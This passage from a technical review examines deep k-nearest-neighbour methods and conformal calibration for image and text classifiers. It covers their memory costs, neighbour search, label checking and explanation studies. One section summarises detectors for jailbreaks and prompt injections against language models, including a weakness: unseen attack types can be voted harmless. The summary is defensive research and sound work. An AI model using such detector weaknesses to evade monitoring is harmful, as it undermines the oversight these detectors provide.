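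The comparison changes both the network and the nonconformity score, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. The calibration set was also used to decide when to stop training, which could make its scores slightly lower than those of new inputs and weaken the guarantee. On the clothing images, the share of prediction sets containing the true label was still close to its target.

### Neighbours in transformers

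Most text models are now transformers, whose layers process all the words together and output a vector for each word or word fragment. BERT and RoBERTa, two widely used families, add a marker at the start of every input. The marker's vector has a fixed size and can include information from the whole text, so it can be used to represent the text.

In *Explaining and Improving Model Behavior with k Nearest Neighbor Representations*, Rajani, Krause and colleagues (2020) search for neighbours of this vector only in the last layer, which gave them the best results. They weight the neighbours' labels by distance. They use the network's own prediction when its softmax confidence is above a threshold, and the prediction from the neighbours when it is not.

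The method was tested on entailment datasets including SNLI, a version of SNLI with edited examples (SNLI augmented), ANLI and HANS. People wrote ANLI's examples to fool existing models, and HANS targets shortcuts such as assuming that one sentence entails another because they share the same words.

| Dataset | BERT | BERT with neighbours | RoBERTa | RoBERTa with neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
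| SNLI, small training set | 75.7% | 75.8% | 82.8% | 82.8% |
| SNLI augmented | 70.5% | 71.0% | 76.8% | 77.3% |
| ANLI | 47.2% | 48.5% | 44.4% | 47.9% |
| HANS | 52.4% | 52.4% | 59.3% | 59.6% |

The largest gain is 3.5 points. On HANS, using neighbours raised BERT's accuracy on one group of difficult non-entailment examples from 18.2% to 24.6%. Overall accuracy did not change, so the method must have lost about as many correct answers elsewhere. Rajani and colleagues conclude that neighbours make the model more robust to adversarial inputs, but the experiment measures accuracy on hard sentences, many of them similar to the training data, and does not test whether the neighbours flag an altered sentence. *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2021) groups the method with Wallace and colleagues' as a way of explaining predictions through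 training examples.

### Which layers help to detect foreign text?

The last layer may be best for choosing a label but not for detecting text unlike the training data. *VI-OOD* (2024) compared the 24 layers of a large RoBERTa model using four detection methods. For all four, intermediate layers beat the last one, and the best results came from layers 9 to 13, counting from 0.

Other detectors combine the layers. *Beyond Mahalanobis-Based Scores for Textual OOD Detection* (Colombo, Gomes and colleagues, 2022) aggregates all the hidden layers and measures how central an input is within the training data. *Unsupervised Layer-wise Score Aggregation for Textual OOD Detection* (2023) computes existing scores at every layer and learns from data how to combine them. *Understanding, Detecting, and Separating Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Samples in Text Classification* (2022) scores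 an input at each of 12 layers by its likelihood under a bell-shaped distribution fitted to each class.

This work supports DkNN's assumption that earlier layers hold useful evidence, though not its counting of labels.

### Conformal scores from one transformer layer

Vellore and Jha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Transformers*, bring neighbours and conformal p-values together in a method called CONFIDE. It searches one layer of BERT or RoBERTa, chosen separately for each model and task. For each label, the nonconformity score is

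average distance to the k nearest examples with the label / average distance to the k nearest examples with other labels

This ratio is close to the inverse of the trust score, but with k neighbours instead of one. CONFIDE compares it with the ratios of a calibration set and reports credibility as DkNN defines it. It normally uses the vector of the start marker. Alternatively, it can pad or cut every text to 512 positions and join the vectors of all positions into one. The joined vectors need far more memory, and the same phrase can look different if it occurs a few words later.

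The table compares the network's accuracy with that of the CONFIDE variant tuned for accuracy. BERT-tiny has two layers and RoBERTa-base has twelve.

| Task | BERT-tiny | With CONFIDE | RoBERTa-base | With CONFIDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable grammar (CoLA) | 58.6% | 69.0% | 84.1% | 85.0% |
| Paraphrases (MRPC) | 70.1% | 73.0% | 88.2% | 88.5% |
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 83.0% | 83.7% | 93.2% | 93.5% |

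The gains are small for the larger model, and its accuracy on the MultiRC reading task fell from 74.7% to 43.0%. Some figures are also doubtful. Vellore and Jha give 4.09 points as the largest gain for BERT-tiny, but their CoLA results show a gain of more than ten. On the WNLI task, most accuracies correspond to a whole number of correct answers out of 71 examples, but the 83.6% for CONFIDE does not.

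On CoLA with BERT-tiny, the prediction sets contained the true label less often than they should, which is more worrying for a conformal method. For unacceptable sentences, this coverage fell to zero at every allowed error rate above 25%, so much of the accuracy gain may come from favouring the larger class. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the model answered "true" to 906 of the 1,237 questions whose answer was "false". Mean credibility was 0.58 for questions whose answer was "false" and 0.65 for those whose answer was "true", so the scores were little help in detecting the problem.

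Calibrating each class separately helped, but on one small dataset with three classes, coverage of the "neutral" class stayed below 50% at every error rate tested. Vellore and Jha blame violations of exchangeability, along with vague labels and scarce data. However, their formula cannot give a p-value below 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of calibration examples in the class. At error rates below that, every prediction set should contain every label, whatever the data. If the tested range included such rates, the low coverage points to a bug in the code.

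These experiments measure prediction sets on each task's own test data and do not include foreign or altered text. As with the trust score, the ratio should approach 1 for distant inputs. Such inputs should therefore have low credibility if ordinary examples usually have much smaller ratios.

### Detecting attacks on language models

Recent work on large language models tries to detect jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get harmful answers, and prompt injections, which insert instructions that override those of the application. *SALLIE* (Azov, Rivlin and Shtar, 2026) detects both with a layer-by-layer neighbour vote. It uses the vector at the last position of the prompt, because that position can draw on everything before it.

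At each layer in a chosen range, SALLIE finds the most similar stored prompts by cosine similarity and computes the share that are malicious, then averages these shares over the layers. This is the same pooled vote as in DkNN, with two labels and fewer layers, but a tuned threshold replaces conformal calibration. Azov and colleagues set the threshold to flag at most 0.1% of harmless validation prompts.

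SALLIE reached a combined F1 score of 0.87 on text and images with a version of the model Phi-3.5 that accepts both. F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct, and its maximum is 1. SALLIE flagged 0.5% of harmless text prompts in the test, five times the intended limit. Some of the test prompts came from different collections than the validation prompts, and such a change would also undermine a conformal guarantee.

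SALLIE needs examples of both attacks (about 20,000 here) and harmless prompts (about 45,000). Its score measures which group a prompt resembles more. A new kind of attack that resembles neither group could still be voted harmless, a weakness DkNN also shows with inputs far from its training data.

Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026) address new attacks directly in *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, using conformal p-values but not nearest neighbours. They treat each known attack method on a given model as a source. For each source, they measure a prompt's Mahalanobis distance from that source's known prompts in a compressed hidden representation, then use held-out prompts to convert the distance into a p-value. A prompt looks new only if its p-value is low for every source. For a single prompt, this test works like credibility, with sources in place of labels.

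Because any one prompt can look unusual by chance, the detector averages −log p over the last ten prompts for each source and takes the smallest average. A source's average should be about 1 if the prompts fit it well, and would be about 3 if every p-value were 0.05. The detector raises an alarm when the smallest average exceeds a threshold three times in a row. In the experiments, it detected 45.8% of the unseen sources, while a version that accumulates evidence from the whole history detected 64.8%. With the ten-prompt window, an old source stops affecting the detector within 12 prompts of a change.

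*Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior* (2025) also uses hidden states and conformal calibration, but it calibrates small classifiers that predict, before a model has written its answer, what the model will do.

The methods in the table differ in which layers they use and whether they compute conformal p-values. Only the first searches all of a network's layers for neighbours, except on SNLI, where it leaves out the layers that encode the sentences.

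| Work | Layers | Use of neighbours | Conformal p-values | Test on foreign or attacked text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wallace and colleagues | All, except for SNLI | Vote | Only in a side test | None |
| Card and colleagues | Last | All examples, weighted by distance | Yes | None |
| Rajani and colleagues | Last | Vote weighted by distance | No | Accuracy on hard sentences |
| Vellore and Jha | One, chosen by tuning | Ratio of distances | Yes | None |
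| Azov and colleagues | A range | Vote | No | Jailbreaks and injections |
| Qian and colleagues | One compressed representation | None | Yes | Unseen jailbreak sources |

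## What does it take to run, and what else do the neighbours show?

DkNN is demanding to run mainly because it searches every layer, a step most of the text methods drop. Even for small images, the stored representations take up gigabytes. But users can look at the neighbours themselves, which have helped researchers find mislabelled images, though they are weaker evidence of why a network made a prediction.

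### How much memory the representations need

DkNN stores one vector for each training image at each layer. If a layer outputs 20,000 four-byte numbers, the vectors for 60,000 training images take up 60,000 × 20,000 × 4 bytes, or 4.8 GB, for that layer alone.

The layer sizes in Papernot and McDaniel's appendix give the figures for their MNIST network:

| Layer | Numbers per image | Memory for 60,000 images |
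|---|---|---|
| First convolutional | 12,544 | 3.01 GB |
| Second convolutional | 3,200 | 0.77 GB |
| Third convolutional | 128 | 31 MB |
| Output | 10 | 2.4 MB |
| All four | 15,882 | 3.81 GB |

The images take only 47 MB at one byte per pixel. The first layer uses 79% of the memory but supplies only a quarter of the votes.

Larger images and datasets make the early layers impractical. ImageNet's usual training set has about 1.28 million images, and the first layer of a common 50-layer residual network outputs about 800,000 numbers for each image. Storing them would take about 4.1 TB. The last hidden layer outputs 2,048 numbers per image, which take up 10.5 GB.

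### Finding neighbours without comparing everything

For the MNIST network, comparing a new image with every stored vector takes nearly a billion multiplications. Locality-sensitive hashing avoids most of them by comparing the image only with vectors in the same buckets.

Papernot and McDaniel used a refined version, but a simpler one shows how vectors get their buckets. Draw a random plane through the origin and record which side of it each vector lies on. Two vectors at an angle of θ degrees lie on the same side with probability 1 − θ/180. Sixteen planes give each vector a code of 16 bits, which identifies its bucket. Two vectors share the whole code with probability

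(1 − θ/180)^16

The chance that two vectors share a code is 15% if they are 20 degrees apart and less than 0.01% if they are 80 degrees apart. One table would therefore miss most close neighbours, so the method builds several tables from different planes and compares the new vector with every stored one that shares its code in at least one table. With ten tables, it has an 81% chance of finding a neighbour 20 degrees away. If all 60,000 stored vectors were 80 degrees away, it would compare the new vector with only about 50 of them. Twenty tables would raise the 81% to 96%, but would use more memory and require about twice as many comparisons.

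When the search misses a true neighbour, a more distant example usually takes its place in the vote. This matters most near the boundary between two classes, where the replacement may have a different label. The limit on false alarms still holds as long as the same tables are used to find neighbours for the calibration examples and new inputs.

A shortage of candidates is more dangerous because finding fewer than k neighbours leaves fewer to disagree, which can lower the nonconformity score and raise the credibility. Taken literally, the formula gives an input that shares no code with any training example a score of 0 for every label and a credibility of 1. Unusual inputs are most likely to have this problem. A program should therefore widen the search until it has k neighbours, or count the missing ones as disagreeing.

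### Running times and available code

Papernot and McDaniel give no running times. The closest measurements are in *Assurance Monitoring of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components* (Boursinos and Koutsoukos, 2020). They classified traffic signs using MobileNet, a network designed for devices with limited computing power, and searched for neighbours only in the layer before the class scores, which outputs 128 numbers. They stored 19,180 training images in a k-d tree, set k to 15 and computed conformal p-values with DkNN's formula.

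| Nonconformity score | Time per image | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbour vote on raw pixels | 81.1 ms | 836.2 MB |
| Neighbour vote at one layer | 6.9 ms | 71.5 MB |
| Ratio of distances to the nearest examples, one layer | 30 ms | 1.4 GB |
| Ratio of distances to class centres, one layer | 7.2 ms | 40.7 MB |
| Softmax margin | 7.0 ms | 40.7 MB |

The softmax margin needs no stored examples, so its 7 ms is roughly the time it takes to run the network. The vote at one layer took no longer and added about 31 MB. The ratio of distances, which is the inverse of a basic trust score, used far more computing resources because it needs the nearest example of each of the 43 classes.

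The single layer also gave more useful predictions than the pixels. At an allowed error rate of 2%, the vote at one layer produced more than one possible label for 0.2% of the images, compared with 76.5% for the vote on pixels. The computing requirements for the single layer do not apply to the full DkNN, because the first layer of the 2018 MNIST network outputs 98 times as many numbers as the layer the researchers searched.

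On large networks, researchers have mostly avoided the problem by using one layer. Feng and colleagues did this when they tested DkNN on CLIP for comparison. Their own method, DANCE, also searches a single layer, and its total inference time averaged 0.08 seconds across the 11 datasets on a desktop computer with a powerful graphics card. Libraries such as Google's ScaNN and Facebook's FAISS now make neighbour searches fast, but the early layers must still be stored.

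Papernot and McDaniel built their networks with CleverHans, an open-source library for research on adversarial examples. Snyk dates version 4.0.0 of the library to July 2021. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, lists that version as the latest and shows no new code for almost two years. The scio library is the more recent option.

### Choosing k, the layers and the calibration set

The number of neighbours, k, does not affect how much DkNN stores. A small k makes the vote coarse, and one mislabelled training image can sway it. A large k includes neighbours further from the input and can exceed the number of training images in a rare class. Researchers have used values from 5 to 75, so the original setting is not a general rule.

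Tuning k requires labelled data, which should be separate from the calibration set and the test images. Papernot and McDaniel do not specify which examples they used for their grid search.

Leaving out layers saves the most memory but may weaken the defence. Without its first layer, the MNIST network would need 0.80 GB instead of 3.81 GB. In that layer, though, attacked digits generally still had neighbours with their true label, so a user would have to test the smaller version.

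The calibration set takes almost no memory, because DkNN only has to keep one score per example, but it does need labelled data. Small thresholds need large calibration sets. By the limit for DkNN's formula, a threshold of 0.01 rejects on average up to 1.07% of ordinary inputs with 750 calibration examples, and up to 1.96% with 50.

Feng and colleagues had limited data, so they used 40% of each dataset to fit their adapter, 40% for calibration and 20% for testing. Instead of setting aside more data for the neighbour search, they searched the calibration set itself, leaving out each calibration example when computing its own score. The strict guarantee then no longer holds, because the neighbours of a new input and those of a calibration example are drawn from different collections. Results were very similar in a check with separate sets.

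### Mislabelled test images

Papernot and McDaniel also used credibility to check the test data, by looking for images where DkNN predicted a label other than the recorded one with high credibility. Every MNIST and SVHN example they print has a wrong or disputable label. One MNIST image shows a 4 labelled 9, and one SVHN image shows a 5 labelled 1. In another MNIST image, the writer seems to have corrected a 5 into a 0. Two SVHN images are labelled with a neighbouring digit, partly cut off at the left edge, instead of the digit in the centre. The same search found no mislabelled traffic signs.

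This can shorten a manual check. DkNN disagreed with the recorded label on about 0.9% of MNIST test images, or roughly 80, so a person could look at all of them. SVHN would have more than 2,000, and sorting them by credibility would show where to start. But Papernot and McDaniel do not report how many images their search returned or what share had bad labels. They also did not try the search with softmax confidence, which might have found the same images.

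Mislabelled images are particularly harmful in the calibration set. Suppose that eight of 750 calibration digits have a wrong label and almost none of each digit's 300 neighbours share that label, so the eight nonconformity scores are close to 300. With ten classes, the winning label of any new input has at least 30 votes, so its score is at most 270. All eight calibration scores are higher, so every input has a credibility of at least 8/750, or 0.011, and a threshold of 0.01 would reject nothing. Inspecting the calibration examples with the highest scores before using a low threshold can help find such errors.

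Papernot and Frosst suggest that the neighbours of a wrong prediction could also reveal tampered training data. The altered examples are likely to be among those neighbours, and removing them before retraining could repair the network.

Peri and colleagues tested a similar idea on CIFAR-10 in *Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-Label Data Poisoning Attacks*. In a clean-label attack, the altered training images have labels that look correct to a person, but their representations lie close to that of an image from another class. An altered image's label therefore tends to differ from those of its neighbours. The defence detected over 99% of the altered images in two kinds of attack, and removing them did not harm the network's performance. This is stronger evidence than the printed MNIST and SVHN examples because the researchers knew which images had been altered.

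The choice of k matters here too. If ten altered images with the same wrong label lie close together and k is 10, nine of each image's ten neighbours may be other altered images, so the vote would support that label.

### The basketball photograph

Papernot and McDaniel tested neighbours as explanations using a photograph of Barack Obama throwing an American football in a stadium. Pierre Stock and Moustapha Cissé, studying bias in residual networks trained on ImageNet, had shown that one classified the photograph as "basketball". Papernot and McDaniel reproduced the result with a publicly available network and retrieved the ten training images of the predicted class that were closest to it at the last hidden layer.

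The ten images showed seven black and three white basketball players. In many of them, a ball similar in colour to the football was in the air near the top. When Papernot and McDaniel cropped the football out of the photograph, the prediction changed to "racket". The new neighbours all showed white tennis players, mostly dressed in white with a hand in the air, against a green background like the one in the photograph. Papernot and McDaniel conjecture that the ball contributed to the first prediction, either instead of skin colour or in addition to it.

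The strongest evidence here comes from the cropping rather than the neighbours, because cropping the image changed the prediction. The loss of the ball is the obvious explanation, but cropping also removes some background and changes the person's position and size in the frame. Painting over only the ball would be a cleaner test, much like Wallace and colleagues' removal of single words.

The neighbours alone cannot show why the model predicted "basketball", because the search covered only images of that class and would have excluded any closer images from other classes. DkNN does not usually restrict the search to one class or use a single layer, as this example did.

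The neighbours' skin colour is hard to interpret without knowing how common each skin colour is in each class. If half of the basketball images showed black players, ten images drawn at random would include at least seven of them 17% of the time. If most did, seven out of ten would be unremarkable. Both crops showed the same person, so skin colour alone did not determine the prediction, but it could have influenced both results. Testing that would take many pairs of photographs that differ in little except the person's skin colour.

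Similarity between representations also doesn't establish that these training images caused the prediction. Papernot and McDaniel suggest removing ambiguous training images or adding new ones to correct such a bias, but leave this to future work. Retraining the network without the ten neighbours would test their influence directly. The example covers only one photograph and one layer, so it is a source of hypotheses about the network. A person still has to choose which of the many shared features to investigate.

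### Do neighbours help people?

Papernot and Frosst argue that a doctor who can see which training records support a diagnosis doesn't have to trust the system blindly or distrust it completely. The 2018 experiments did not include a user study, so they provide no evidence for this benefit. Researchers have since run controlled studies with related methods.

*Won't you see my neighbor?* (2022) tests whether seeing an image's neighbours helps people predict what a classifier will do with it. In the study, 149 participants predicted the classifier's results for 60 images. One group saw only the image, and the other also saw its four closest neighbours. This comparison isolates the effect of the neighbours, but the researchers chose them on a two-dimensional t-SNE map of the data. Such maps distort distances, so these may not be the nearest images in the network's own representation.

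*CoProNN* (2024) tests whether explanations based on nearest neighbours help people identify wild bees. All 80 participants saw the network's predictions, but only one group also saw the explanations. Each person classified ten images, two of which the network had got wrong. These errors matter because an explanation that made people trust every prediction would look helpful if the study used only images the network had got right.

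The study in *PCNN* (2023) is the most relevant to the basketball example. Participants saw an image with five neighbours and accepted or rejected the network's label. In one condition, all five neighbours came from the predicted class, as in Papernot and McDaniel's search. In the other, each came from a different probable class, so that people could compare the alternatives. According to the paper's full title, neighbours from probable classes improve accuracy for both people and AI systems.

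How an explanation presents the neighbours may also matter. *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy* (2022) compares ordinary neighbours with explanations that match parts of the input to parts of similar images. It attributes the improvements named in its title to the matched parts. A person shown a whole basketball scene has to guess whether the ball, the pose or the player made it similar to the input, and matched parts narrow the choice.

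Participants in these studies see one set of neighbours for each image. A controlled study of DkNN would still need to establish whether people can use 300 neighbours from four layers, or a change in the neighbours' labels from one layer to the next.
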